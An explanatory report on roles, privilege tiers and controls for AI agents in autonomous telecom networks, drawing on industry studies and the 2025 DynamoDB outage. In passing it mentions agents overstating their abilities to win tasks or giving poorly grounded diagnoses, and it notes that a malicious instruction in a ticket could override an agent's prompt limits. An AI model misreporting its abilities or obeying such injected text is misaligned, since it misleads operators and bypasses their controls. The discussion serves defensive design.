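# Roles, privilege tiers and lifecycle of AI agents in autonomous networks

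## Autonomous networks and the agents that work in them

An autonomous network is a telecom network that configures, optimises and repairs itself within goals and limits set by its operator. Operators have used scripts and fixed rules to automate parts of their networks for decades. They are now adding AI agents, software that takes a goal, reasons over the state of the network, and recommends or carries out actions through tools. One agent may only read alarms and name the likely cause of a fault, while another may change the settings of equipment that carries emergency calls. The operator has to decide what job each agent has, what it may access and change, and who checks its work at every stage from design to retirement.

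Most of the rules for such agents are still guidance or drafts, and several bodies write them. TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, defines the levels of autonomy that the industry uses. The NGMN Alliance, led by mobile operators, publishes mobile operators' requirements but does not set standards. 3GPP writes the standards for mobile networks, and the IETF writes those for internet protocols. ETSI is a European standards institute, and the O-RAN Alliance specifies open interfaces between the parts of the radio network.

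### The parts of a network

A mobile network has three main domains, each with its own equipment and management. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas and base stations that exchange signals with phones. The transport network carries the traffic onward over fibre, microwave links and routers. The core checks who the subscriber is, sets up the connection, applies the terms of the subscriber's contract and passes the traffic to the internet or another operator. A video call crosses all three domains, so a fault in any of them can disrupt it. The call can also fail when every domain meets its own performance targets. NGMN Alliance's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026) lists this problem among the reasons for coordinating work across domains.

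Engineers seldom log in to a base station or router directly. Each domain has controllers, software that collects measurements and alarms from the devices and configures them. The operations support systems (OSS) sit above the controllers. They store the fault tickets and equipment inventory, and provide the monitoring screens for staff in a network operations centre. Newer radio networks also have a management platform that hosts small applications, called rApps, for jobs such as balancing load between cells.

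An agent can run at any of these layers. In *AI agents in the telecommunication network architecture*, the equipment maker Ericsson places agents in management platforms, rApps and even the core, where an agent could take over the function that decides which policy applies to a connection.

### The closed loop and the autonomy levels

Automation of this kind runs as a closed loop. Software observes the network, analyses what it finds, decides on a change, makes it, and observes again to see whether it worked. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* describes a control system that keeps comparing live measurements with a target and adjusts the network until they match, with no person involved. A thermostat does the same for a room, but on a smaller scale. During a winter storm in January 2026, the American operator T-Mobile used its automation to make about 30,000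 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected, as Fierce Network reported in *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*.

In an autonomous network, the target is usually an intent, a statement of the result the operator wants, such as a delay of 15 milliseconds. The software works out how to achieve that result.

TM Forum's scale from 0 to 5 rates how much of this loop runs without people. Vangjeli, Tiller, Bushaus and colleagues (2024), in *Level 4 industry blueprint*, a TM Forum guide, divide the loop into five activities and assign each one to people, to the system or to both:

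| Level | Acting | Observing | Analysing | Deciding | Setting the intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | people | people | people | people | people |
| 1, assisted | both | both | people | people | people |
| 2, partial | system | both | both | people | people |
| 3, conditional | system | system | both | both | people |
| 4, high | system | system | system | system | both |
| 5, full | system | system | system | system | system |

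Levels 1 to 4 apply only to selected scenarios, while Level 5 covers all scenarios. A scenario is one kind of work in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. The level therefore rates an operation rather than a single agent or, strictly speaking, a company. For example, an operator can save energy in its radio network at Level 4 and still change router settings largely by hand.

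Take one task: customers in a district complain that calls drop, and the cause is a wrong setting in the core.

At Level 2, monitoring software gathers the alarms, and fixed rules group those that seem related. An engineer uses the grouped alarms to find the cause and chooses the remedy, and the system then runs the commands. If no rule fits, the engineer has to investigate from the beginning and perhaps write a new script.

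At Level 3, the software monitors the network by itself. Within one domain, it also does part of the analysis and makes some of the decisions, under policies that engineers can reprogram as conditions change. The NGMN Alliance places fault management in core networks at roughly this level today. It says fault management has not advanced further because preset rules work poorly when conditions change, faults that cross domains still require people from several teams, and major decisions require human oversight.

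At Level 4, the complaint itself starts the repair. In NGMN Alliance's sketch, a supervisory agent divides the work among other agents. It first asks the radio network's fault agent, which finds a possible cause but with low confidence, so the supervisory agent also asks the core network's agent. If the two name different causes and propose conflicting repairs, the supervisory agent compares their findings and resolves the conflict. The domain agents then carry out the repair, with a person involved in high-risk steps, and the supervisory agent checks that service has returned. NGMN Alliance presents this as an illustration of a target, not as a running system.

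Even that target leaves some work to people. For fault management at Level 4, Vangjeli and colleagues set a goal of handling at least 90% of the sub-scenarios automatically, but they keep manual review for certain repairs that software could make remotely. For a broken part on a mast, the system only diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair.

A human in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the agent act by itself and steps in only for exceptions. One Level 4 process can use both arrangements, depending on the risk of each step. Both need screens that show engineers what an agent proposes or is doing, and many of these do not exist yet, according to NGMN Alliance.

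An operator can also try a change on a digital twin, a model of the network detailed enough to show engineers or agents the likely effect of a new setting before anyone applies it to live equipment. Twins have spread more slowly than expected because they cost a lot to maintain, according to Fierce Network's *Accenture: 79% of telcos still at Level 0/1 network automation*. If a twin no longer matches the network, a change that works on the twin can bring down the real network.

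### What an agent adds, and what it consists of

In rule-based automation, an engineer specifies the trigger, condition and response in advance. This works well for repetitive tasks with clear boundaries. An agent starts from a goal instead. Most of the new agents rely on a large language model, so they can read a free-text ticket or a repair manual along with the measurements, choose which system to query, form a plan, and revise it when the first explanation fails. The same intent can lead to different short-lived goals as conditions vary. For example, to hold the delay at 15 milliseconds, an agent might reroute traffic in the morning and move users to a neighbouring cell in the evening.

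This flexibility makes agents less predictable. An engineer can read a rule and know, at least in principle, what it will do, but cannot do the same with a language model. Operators can filter the model's output, restrict its tools and confine its code to a sandbox, but Ericsson concedes that these measures cannot guarantee correct behaviour. Ericsson adds that an agent is harder to evaluate than a conventional AI model, because the evaluator has to examine every step as well as the result. A test of the outcome alone would pass an agent that queried the wrong system twice and then repaired the fault by luck.

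Agents will mostly work on top of the older automation. Some radio functions have to respond within 10 milliseconds to 1 second and behave predictably, and the NGMN Alliance leaves these functions to existing controllers and applications. The agent reasons more slowly about goals and uses those applications as tools.

Ericsson takes the stricter view that an agent is only one way of building a function the standards already describe, so the function's existing interfaces and authorisations still apply. This argument is reassuring about agents inside the core, because an agent that performs the policy function has no more reach than the old policy function had. It is less reassuring about a supervisory agent, whose power lies in the other agents it can instruct. The NGMN Alliance finds that current frameworks do not settle how to manage the identity and safe operation of agents across domains.

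It is tempting to treat an agent as one program with a version number. In practice it is a composite, and a change to any part can change what it does:

- The model does the reasoning. A newer version may read the same alarms differently.
- The prompts are the written instructions that come with every task. If someone deletes the sentence that tells a fault agent to check for planned maintenance, the agent may start "repairing" sites that engineers have switched off on purpose.
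- The knowledge is what the agent looks up, such as network maps, manuals and past tickets. An outdated map can send a sound line of reasoning to the wrong router.
- The memory holds what the agent has stored from earlier work, so two copies of one agent can drift apart after a few months in different regions.
- The tools are the programs through which it observes and acts.
- The permissions decide which of those tools will obey it, and on which equipment.

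Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for offering tools to language models. Ericsson advises building each tool as a high-level task that bundles several low-level commands, which simplifies the agent's job. However, a supplier can then change what an agent does to the network by revising the commands inside a tool, even if the agent and its request stay the same.

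Memory and learning raise a related problem. NGMN Alliance warns that an agent that passed a certification may no longer pass it after adapting itself. In the same document, it says the industry still lacks detailed frameworks for governing agents across their lifecycle.

### Where operators stand in 2026

Published figures on operators' autonomy levels appear to conflict. Fierce Network reported that in TM Forum's March 2026 report, based on 125 respondents in 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. IBM Institute for Business Value, working with TM Forum on 2025 data, found 7% of operators at Level 0, 31% at Level 1, 35% at Level 2, 22% at Level 3 and 6% at Level 4, an average of 1.9. In the same survey, 22% expected to reach Level 4 within three years. Tejas Rao of the consultancy Accenture told Fierce Network that about 79% of operators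 were still at Level 0 or 1, roughly twice the 38% in IBM's survey. *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, by the consultancy Bain, gives an average of 3.7 for 2025.

Much of the gap comes from differences in what was assessed. Bain's average covers only the scenarios that operators chose to assess with TM Forum's evaluation tool, and about 55% of assessments concerned fault management. Across all domains and applications, Bain places most operators at Level 1 or 2. An earlier Bain brief, *Accelerating autonomous networks*, reported that 20% of surveyed operators were at Level 4 or 5, but only in select domains.

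Scores also vary widely by type of work. In Bain's data, energy saving averages 3.9, fault management 2.7, and network change, which covers adjustments to equipment and configuration, only 1.9. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* attributes the overwhelming majority of today's outages to human error during network changes. Operators have therefore done the least to automate the work where automation could prevent the most damage, though a faulty agent could also do a great deal of damage there.

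Most of these levels are self-assessments. TM Forum has found its evaluation tool too subjective and high-level and is working on improvements, according to Fierce Network. It also runs a service that validates operators' scores, which it announced in *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*. Bain counts around 40 validated evaluations from 13 operators, most of them in Asia and none based in North America. Validated scores are better evidence than survey answers, but each covers only one scenario. They allow comparison over time within that scenario. For example, the Thai operator AIS moved from 3.2 to 3.8 in radio fault management between October 2024 and November 2025. Bain's overall average rose by 1.1 points from 2024 to 2025, but this is a less reliable sign of progress because the mix of scenarios may also have changed.

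Accenture's 79% is the hardest figure to interpret, because putting four in five operators at the bottom of the scale does not fit well with the company's own report. *The network that thinks for every customer* (2026), based on a survey of 250 executives in January and February 2026, describes operators as being in the "intermediate stages" of the scale. The forecasts do agree, since Rao's 22% expecting Level 4 by 2030 and 10% expecting Level 5 add up to about the one in three given in the report.

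Apart from that figure, the estimates are fairly consistent. A typical operator is around Level 2 across its whole network, and a few leaders have reached Level 4 in particular scenarios. TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*, which covers research by the analysis arm of the mobile industry's association, reports that more than two thirds of operators are at Level 2 or below and that most expect to reach Level 4 around 2030. Some will choose to stop earlier. The IBM Institute for Business Value found that many domains settle at Level 3 because gaps in the data or regulatory limits outweigh the extra return from going higher.

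None of these levels is defined by the number of agents in a network. In TM Forum's survey, almost a third of respondents had brought generative AI into network operations, while most were still planning for both generative and agentic AI. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, writes that the agents now going into networks analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, while deciding and acting without people remains the longer-term ambition. China Telecom and Huawei won a TM Forum award in June 2026 for a project whose title refers to more than 900 AI agents in China Telecom's operations, according to the press release in Foster (2026), *China Telecom and Huawei Win TM Forum 2026 Excellence Award*. That figure does not show how many of the agents can change anything.

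TM Forum continues to award autonomous network validations, including more than 35 at its Innovate Asia event in November 2026, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026). Tanner's *DNB and Ericsson expand Level 4 autonomy to RAN fault management* reports that the Malaysian wholesale operator DNB and Ericsson have obtained a Level 4 validation for AI-driven fault management in the radio network.

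## Roles: how work is divided among agents

A role is the job an operator gives an agent, such as diagnosing radio faults or coordinating other agents. It determines the kind of task the agent takes on, the part of the network it deals with and who receives its results. The agent keeps its role from one task to the next. A single task might be to find out why calls dropped in one district last night.

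An agent's role is separate from its permissions. Two agents can both diagnose radio faults even if one is only allowed to read alarms and the other is also allowed to restart a cell. The NGMN Alliance distinguishes an agent's identity, role and permissions. The identity stays the same throughout the agent's life so that its track record stays attached to it. The role should be narrow. The operator should grant permissions just before a task and let them expire soon after. A repair agent waiting for work then still has its role but no permission to change anything.

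A role is also separate from a software process. *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture for AI-driven Network Operations* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document without the status of a standard), describes two kinds of task agent. A persistent one may watch for anomalies for months. An ephemeral one starts up for a single troubleshooting step and then disappears, so hundreds of processes could fill the same role in a week. The registry lists what ephemeral agents can do, but not each individual agent. Conversely, in a simple system, one agent with a set of tools fills two roles, coordinating the work and carrying it out.

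Combining roles in one process saves effort but makes them harder to keep separate. In the May 2026 version of the draft, Wu and colleagues warn that a person allowed to use only the fault functions of a combined agent might also reach its optimisation functions. They add that ordinary system logs do not show which agent used a tool. An operator that wants to keep the roles separate therefore has to give each one its own credentials and log entries, even if one program performs them all.

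### Three ways to divide the work

Most proposals start with a hierarchy in which a supervisory agent works across domains, each domain has its own agent, and sub-agents below it do narrow jobs such as reading one kind of log. Copilots are outside this hierarchy and advise engineers, who make the decisions. ETSI's *Study on the Utilization of Agents in Autonomous Networks* (2026) separates copilots from agents that decide for themselves. It divides the agents that decide for themselves into supervised agents, which wait for approval before critical actions, and fully autonomous agents.

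A hierarchy makes it clear which agent is responsible for a task and where a dispute should go. It also keeps the details of each domain with the agent that manages it. In an energy-saving example from Wu and colleagues, a multi-domain agent oversees one agent for the IP network and another for the optical network. The multi-domain agent shows engineers the energy use of the whole network, while each domain agent uses a digital twin to work out which parts of its own network to adjust.

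The drawback is that the supervisory agent works from summaries, so it may miss details that domain agents leave out. Every cross-domain job also depends on this one agent, so its mistakes can spread to all the domains below. The NGMN Alliance finds limited guidance on how such hierarchies should grow with the network, and no standard method for deciding how many agents a network needs.

Another approach is to divide agents by function. Barros (2025), in *The Case for a Horizontal Federated AI Operating System for Telcos*, proposes a shared software platform that would admit only a few types of agent. Anomaly detection agents look for faults in measurements and logs. Experience agents estimate the quality that users perceive. Forecasting agents predict when the operator will break a service-level agreement, a contractual promise about quality. Optimisation agents trade off energy, delay and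 coverage and recommend new settings. Capacity agents forecast traffic.

In this proposal, each type of agent has a fixed format for its inputs and outputs. An operator could test a forecasting agent on last year's traffic, then replace it with another supplier's without rebuilding the rest. Wu and colleagues divide functions more finely, with separate agents for identifying, diagnosing, repairing and predicting faults.

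Dividing work by function becomes awkward when the functions have conflicting goals. At two in the morning, for example, an energy agent may try to switch off a cell that a coverage agent is trying to keep on. Both agents are doing their jobs correctly, but with incomplete information.

A third approach divides work by phase of the network's life. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Optical Networks*, assign one agent to each of six phases: planning, deployment, operation, maintenance, upgrade and decommissioning. These phases apply to fibre and equipment, which can last for decades, and are unrelated to the lifecycle of the agents. For example, the Upgrade Agent upgrades the network but does not update itself.

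A Network Director receives the operator's goals and oversees the six phase agents. Three other agents distribute tasks, store shared memory and check security for all of them. Each phase agent has specialists under it. To plan a ring of four sites, for example, the Planning Agent asks one specialist to choose fibre routes and equipment, and another to calculate the settings and the performance margin the links would have when new. If the margin is large enough, the plan goes to the Deployment Agent. Its specialists guide the field crews and then retune the equipment, because the real fibre may differ slightly from the plan.

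Zhang and colleagues argue that dividing work by phase makes ownership clear because each phase has its own goals, constraints and data. For example, a planning agent compares suppliers and costs, while an operating agent has to protect live traffic. This division also lets the planning, deployment and decommissioning agents start only when their phase begins, so an agent that can take equipment out of service does not have to run during normal operation.

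The other three phase agents run all the time and share the same equipment. If the optical power on a link falls, the Operation Agent first tries to correct it. If that fails, the agent that distributes tasks passes the problem to the Maintenance Agent for troubleshooting or to the Upgrade Agent for new hardware. Which agent should handle the problem depends on the cause, which is unknown at the start. Roles also overlap in the proposal itself, where a specialist under the Operation Agent helps with software upgrades. Zhang and colleagues present the framework as a roadmap and illustrate it with individual cases, such as moving a 400-gigabit-per-second service to a new path. They do not report a system that has managed a network through all six phases.

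One agent can fit all three schemes at once. An agent that diagnoses radio faults may be a sub-agent by position, a diagnosis agent by function and a maintenance agent by phase. This makes it harder for agents to find one another. In an example from ETSI, one agent is registered as a "fault management agent" and another, from a different domain, as an "analyser agent". The first has difficulty finding the second, which it needs to investigate a cross-domain fault, because their descriptions do not match.

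ETSI suggests that the registry offer a list of groups, such as fault management or energy efficiency, for agents to join when they register. An agent that finds no suitable group may create one, so two suppliers could still invent different names for the same job.

### From customer ticket to repair

In the NGMN Alliance's example of Level 4 fault management, the path from ticket to repair has eight steps:

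1. A customer's incident ticket reaches the cross-domain fault agent, which is the supervisory agent here.
2. The supervisory agent interprets the ticket and gives a task to the fault agent of the radio network.
3. The radio fault agent supervises its own domain and passes a narrower task to a sub-agent.
4. The radio sub-agents exchange information directly, and agents can call tools or a digital twin. The radio fault agent then reports a likely cause in the radio network, but with limited confidence.
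5. The supervisory agent turns to the core network's agent.
6. The core agent gives a task to an agent below it.
7. If the radio and core agents name different causes, the supervisory agent compares their findings and settles any conflict between the proposed repairs.
8. If the repair needs work on site, field engineers carry it out with help from copilots.

The process can also begin at step 3, when the radio agent detects a fault before any customer complains. The operator remains accountable for everything the agents do.

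Step 7 is the hardest. If customers report dropped calls, the radio agent might attribute them to a handover setting, which controls when a phone moves from one cell to the next, while the core agent attributes them to a timer that ends connections too early. The supervisory agent can look for patterns that fit only one explanation. If calls also drop for people who stay within one cell, the handover setting is probably not the whole cause. If other districts that use the same timer have no trouble, the core agent's explanation looks weaker.

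To compare the two conclusions, the supervisory agent also needs the evidence behind them. The NGMN Alliance wants agents to share which equipment or services are affected, their diagnostic evidence, their confidence and their assessment of risk. Confidence alone would be a poor basis for choosing, because agents from two suppliers may calculate "80%" differently. Making both repairs at once could restore service without showing which repair had worked, and might leave an unnecessary change in the network.

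When the evidence is inconclusive, the operator's policies must determine what happens next. They may rank one objective above another, require the agents to make a new plan, require approval for a risky repair or refer the case to engineers.

The order of the steps is also a weakness, because the supervisory agent calls the core agent only after the radio agent has expressed doubt. If the radio agent were confident but wrong, the supervisory agent might go straight to the wrong repair and discover the mistake only when it checked whether service had returned. Consulting both domains from the start would reduce that risk but add work to every ticket.

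Dividing agents by domain also limits the information each one can see. In another example from ETSI, an agent for the IP network is investigating a base-station fault but cannot continue because it lacks configuration data and traffic logs from the radio domain. It tells the agent that assigned the task why it has stopped and what it needs. Operators have to plan for such requests when they define roles, or a task can stall even though the missing data exists elsewhere.

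### Coordination and conflict

Under centralised coordination, one agent assigns tasks and settles disputes for the whole group. Under hierarchical coordination, each level does this for the level below. Peer-to-peer agents deal with one another directly.

An operator can combine these styles. In the fault-management example, a central agent assigns the work and resolves conflicts, while the domain agents exchange reports and data directly. Agents can also post their findings in a shared data space, so they don't have to send every log through the supervisory agent.

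The NGMN Alliance recommends centralised or hierarchical coordination for complex and cross-domain tasks, where two agents might repeat the same work or each assume that the other is doing it. Peer-to-peer coordination suits local tasks, such as one sub-agent asking its neighbour for a measurement. Peers can likewise negotiate conflicts when little is at stake, but a conflict that crosses domains, carries high risk or involves policy should go to an agent above them or to the operator's decision process.

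For example, when the agents for radio performance and energy saving conflict, they can exchange forecasts, but they cannot determine through negotiation how much coverage the operator is willing to give up for a lower electricity bill. That is a business decision, and the cross-domain agent can apply it only if the operator has already made it.

ETSI describes how agents could negotiate over a task. The agent that has the task finds others with the right abilities and sends them the details. They reply with their willingness, constraints or costs, and the first agent chooses the best offer. The chosen agent formally accepts terms such as the deadline and the quality of the result, then reports back when finished. Negotiation works well when conditions change quickly, since an overloaded agent can decline. However, it takes several rounds of messages, and an agent that overstates its abilities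 could win work it does badly. ETSI therefore includes performance history among the factors agents can consider.

Two introductory TM Forum guides for Level 4 networks discuss similar topics. *IG1251D AN Agent Architecture v1.1.0* (2025) describes types of agent and how they interact, and *IG1251E Multi-Agent Architectures v1.0.0* (2025) covers discovery and negotiation.

Agents from different suppliers still need a common language to coordinate their work. Google released a general protocol, Agent2Agent, in April 2025, and TM Forum has an extension of it for telecoms. The NGMN Alliance considers this work promising but says the industry still lacks a widely adopted protocol with shared meanings, which makes true autonomy across several suppliers impossible today. For now, an operator will find it easier to coordinate agents within one supplier's system than across several.

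### Why radio applications become tools

Agents are likely to call existing radio applications, including xApps as well as rApps. xApps run on a controller closer to the base stations and can react in less than a second. The NGMN Alliance describes such applications as "precision tools" for agents.

Operators have already validated these applications, and each has a limited scope. But an rApp often improves one measurement without accounting for the effect on other domains. An agent could weigh those effects. Before a football match, for example, it might decide that capacity matters more than energy that evening, pause the energy-saving application and give the load-balancing application a new target. The load-balancing application would still calculate the settings for each cell.

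Speed is another reason for this arrangement. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model takes time to generate its answer piece by piece, and that every simulation on a digital twin adds further delay. For optical networks, Zhang and colleagues likewise prefer conventional software for calculations with well-defined inputs, and use agents to interpret incomplete requests and choose the right tools. They add that conventional software may be enough on its own if the requirements and steps never change.

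Barros would instead host xApps and rApps as agents on the shared platform. Part of the disagreement is about the word "agent", which Barros applies even to small models that make one kind of forecast. The choice still affects the operator's work, because each application treated as an agent has to be registered and supervised, while most of that attention goes to the calling agent if the applications are tools.

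The tool approach looks more likely to prevail because it leaves working control systems in place, but it still requires new tests. An energy-saving application and a load-balancing application may each be safe alone, yet an agent could call them in an order that moves users onto a cell just before that cell shuts down.

### Separate roles in the DynamoDB outage

Separate roles can bring order, but they may not make changes safer, even when a mistake has to get past both the agent that plans a change and the agent that carries it out. An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025 illustrates this, although no AI agent was involved. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault was in conventional automation that had separate components for planning and carrying out changes.

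DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Software finds it through DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. A component called the DNS Planner monitored the servers that receive DynamoDB's traffic and regularly produced plans listing which servers each name should point to. Three copies of a second component, the DNS Enactor, ran independently in separate data-centre zones and applied the plans. AWS separated planning from enacting for availability, and used three Enactors so that the others could continue if one failed.

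Shortly before midnight Pacific time, one Enactor picked up a plan and confirmed that it was newer than the plan in use. That Enactor then ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner kept producing newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them to every name. It then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than the one it had just applied.

At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, so the check was out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan because of its age, although the regional name was now using it. The deletion left the name with no addresses and the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to step in.

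New connections to DynamoDB began to fail at 11:48 pm. Engineers identified the DNS problem within an hour and had restored the records by 2:25 am, but the effects on other services continued until the following afternoon.

The Planner's plans were not faulty, and the clean-up correctly treated the old one as out of date. But the Enactor checked only a plan's age, and nothing stopped an update that would leave a major service without an address. The failure was possible only because two Enactors were working at once, an arrangement meant to keep the system available.

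A related problem appeared later that morning, when a health-checking system began testing new servers before their network settings had fully arrived. It reported failures in healthy load balancers, the machines that spread traffic across servers. Other automation acted on these premature reports and took working capacity out of service until engineers switched off the automatic response.

AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide. Before restarting them, it planned to fix the timing error and add protections against applying incorrect plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove after failed health checks. Such a limit can contain the damage even when the component that triggers the removal is wrong.

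One outage reveals a weakness to look for in designs for AI agents, though it cannot show how often separate roles fail or how many errors they prevent. In the configuration change that Wu and colleagues describe, one agent writes the new settings, a second tests them with a digital twin, a person approves the plan and a third agent sends it to the equipment. The network can change between the test and the last step. The third agent may also request network addresses from a fourth after the approval, so the final configuration could include values that neither the twin nor the person has checked.

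A safer design would have the last agent compare the complete change with the current state of the network just before acting, and stop if the change no longer fits. The agent that tests the plan also needs some independence from the agent that wrote it, because if both use the same model and the same outdated network map, they may well make the same mistake.

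## Privilege tiers: what an agent may read and change

Operators also sort agents into privilege tiers, because an agent's role does not determine how much it may read and change. Agents in the same tier share the same limits on what they may read, propose and change. An agent for radio diagnosis and one for core diagnosis can belong to the same tier, and either can move to another tier without changing its role. Privilege tiers differ from TM Forum's autonomy levels, which rate a whole operation rather than a single agent.

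### A ladder of four tiers

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents in network and IT operations, proposes a ladder of four tiers. It defines each tier as a contract with five parts: the tools an agent may use, the evidence it must collect, the checks its actions must pass (called gates), the records it must leave, and the budgets that limit its time, cost and risk. Read tools fetch information, propose tools draft a plan or a new configuration, and execute tools change the network.

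| Tier | Tools | Evidence | Checks | Rollout and audit | Budgets and measures of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, read-only | search, retrieve, summarise, suggest queries | observations with their source and, where possible, their age | removal of sensitive data, source rules, citations, rate limits | log of tool calls and results, incident summary | limited tool calls, few false citations, evidence found faster |
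| Analyst, read-mostly | the above, plus diagnosis tools such as dependency models | competing explanations, pointers to evidence, search for contradictions | citation of tool results, stopping rules, referral to people, no unsupervised changes | report on the cause, log of queries and discarded explanations | limited time, correct cause near the top of the list, realistic confidence |
| Planner-executor, limited writes | read and propose tools, plus execute tools approved as safe | exact change, preconditions, risk estimate, proof that rollback is possible | policy and safety checks, approvals, canary limits, rollback triggers | staged rollout plan, rollback plan, signed change record, observation period | limited risk and time, no broken safety rule, quick rollback |
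| Closed-loop controller | continuous reading, plus execute tools within a narrow range | continuous log, trigger for each action, evidence of recovery | strict range of actions, automatic rollback, constant monitoring, periodic audits | signed action log, rollback record, scheduled audit of repeated actions | limited frequency and risk of actions, faster repair, long-run stability |

An agent handles the same task differently at each tier. Suppose the cell at a railway station runs out of capacity at eight every weekday, while a neighbouring cell has plenty to spare.

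A copilot can find the load measurements, earlier tickets about the station and the right page of the manual, then summarise them for an engineer. Every statement in the summary needs a source, and the engineer should be able to see how old that source is. The copilot has no tool for drafting a new setting, so its mistakes mostly waste time. Its read access still needs limits, because operational data can include customers' identities and movements. Bilal and colleagues want software to remove sensitive data before the model receives it. Filtering the model's answers would be too late.

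An analyst agent investigates why the overload happens. There may simply be more commuters, the neighbouring cell may have a fault, or someone may have changed the handover setting between the two cells. The agent runs queries that could rule out each explanation. If the neighbouring cell is healthy and the trouble began the day after a handover change, the agent cites both facts in its report and lists the explanations it rejected. The main danger is that the agent gives a coherent explanation with little basis in the network's real state, so the contract requires it to look for contrary evidence and to pass the case to an engineer if the evidence does not settle it.

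A planner-executor can act on the diagnosis. It drafts a new handover setting for the two cells, the conditions that must still hold when the change begins, and the steps for undoing it. Separate software then checks the draft against the operator's policies and invariants, which are properties that must hold at all times. For routers, Bilal and colleagues give examples such as "A can reach B", "A can never reach B", "this traffic passes through the firewall" and "no traffic loops". A similar rule for the station might be that every phone in the area keeps at least one usable cell.

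If the draft passes and any required approval arrives, the change goes to one cell first. Monitoring software restores the old setting if too many calls drop. The agent may have a tool for changing the handover setting but none for restarting the cell.

Bilal and colleagues state that if no change can bypass such a check, and the check is correct for its model of the network, then no sequence of changes can break the rules in that model. This follows by induction, because every permitted change satisfies the rules. The guarantee applies only to the model, so an outdated map or a missing rule breaks it, as does equipment that applies only half of a change. An intermediate configuration can also be unsafe even if the final one is safe, so the rules have to hold throughout the rollout. In the DynamoDB outage, the automation checked only the age of each plan before applying it.

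A closed-loop controller would monitor the station and adjust the handover setting every morning by itself. It might be allowed to change the setting only for those two cells, by up to three steps in either direction, and at most twice an hour. Without the hourly limit, an agent could move the setting back and forth all morning while keeping every change within the permitted range. Bilal and colleagues therefore propose judging such an agent by the network's stability over a long period instead of by one incident.

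Published evidence is scarcer for the higher tiers, and an operator that puts a language-model agent on the top tier today has little to rely on. Among the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues reviewed, one was a copilot, seven were analysts and five were planner-executors. None demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance. Four of the planner-executors carried out limited actions, mostly in test environments, but no study evaluated the full chain from proposal through independent checking and execution to rollback. Companies may run more advanced agents without publishing the details. The contract is also a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole.

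*The requirements of Agent Lifecycle Management* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, July 2026), an Internet-Draft by China Telecom engineers, makes a simpler distinction between an inspection agent, which may only query the state of the network, and a configuration-change agent, which may modify it. On the four-tier ladder, the inspection agent would be a copilot or an analyst, depending on how far it investigates. The configuration-change agent could be a planner-executor or a closed-loop controller, and these need very different checks. The two-way split captures the most important boundary, between reading and writing, but does not help decide how much an agent may write.

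### Autonomy, place, actions and containment

Even four tiers combine things that can vary separately. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's limits along four dimensions. They write for banks and note that other industries would have to revise the details, especially about where an agent works.

For an agent that adjusts antenna tilt, autonomy is how much it does without a person. It might wait for an engineer before every adjustment, or act alone and report afterwards. Its place of operation might be 40 rural cells in normal weather. Its permitted actions might include tilting an antenna by up to two degrees but not restarting the equipment. Containment is the set of controls around the agent, such as a cap on adjustments per hour, expiring credentials and automatic rollback.

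An operator can change an agent's autonomy, actions, controls or surroundings independently. If it moves the antenna agent from rural cells to a city centre, the agent's autonomy, actions and controls stay the same, but a bad adjustment now affects far more people. Hsu and colleagues want an agent to recognise when it has left the surroundings it was assessed for, and then to stop or ask for help. A severe storm could count as leaving those surroundings, even if the antenna agent still managed the same cells.

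Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to undo. The list runs from reading data, through drafting and internal changes, to altering access rights and creating or empowering other agents. Judged by actions alone, they argue, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than a copilot that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The network equivalent would be a copilot that drafts a routing change for an engineer who clicks "accept" without reading it. (Bilal and colleagues would not call that agent a copilot, since theirs cannot draft changes. The word alone says little about an agent's permissions.)

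The tiers are a sensible guide to which checks an agent needs, but a poor ranking of how much harm it could do. The ladder ties greater autonomy to greater power to act, yet a closed-loop controller that adjusts handovers between two cells sits on the top tier and can do less damage than a planner-executor with access to routing in the core. An operator that records only "tier 3" in its inventory would omit the equipment, the list of actions and the controls.

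Keeping the dimensions separate also makes mismatches easier to spot. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access for an agent whose credential permits writing. They would first record the conflict, then test what the agent can actually do.

### How an operator enforces the limits

Telling an agent in its prompt not to change any settings is a weak limit, because the model may misread the instruction or a malicious one in a ticket may override it. Limits are stronger when software that the model cannot alter or bypass enforces them, starting with the agent's identity.

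Each agent needs its own identity, which keeps the logs clear and lets the operator suspend one agent without cutting off others. Sun and colleagues want every request, tool call and operation to be traceable to a particular agent and to whoever authorised it. They list shared identities and excessive permissions among the problems operators will face without such management.

The next principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the accounts and tools its work requires. Bilal and colleagues advise against giving agents general access to a command line, where one login can do almost anything. They prefer narrow tools with fixed kinds of input. For example, a tool that accepts only a cell number and a handover value between -3 and +3 cannot delete a configuration, whatever input the model sends.

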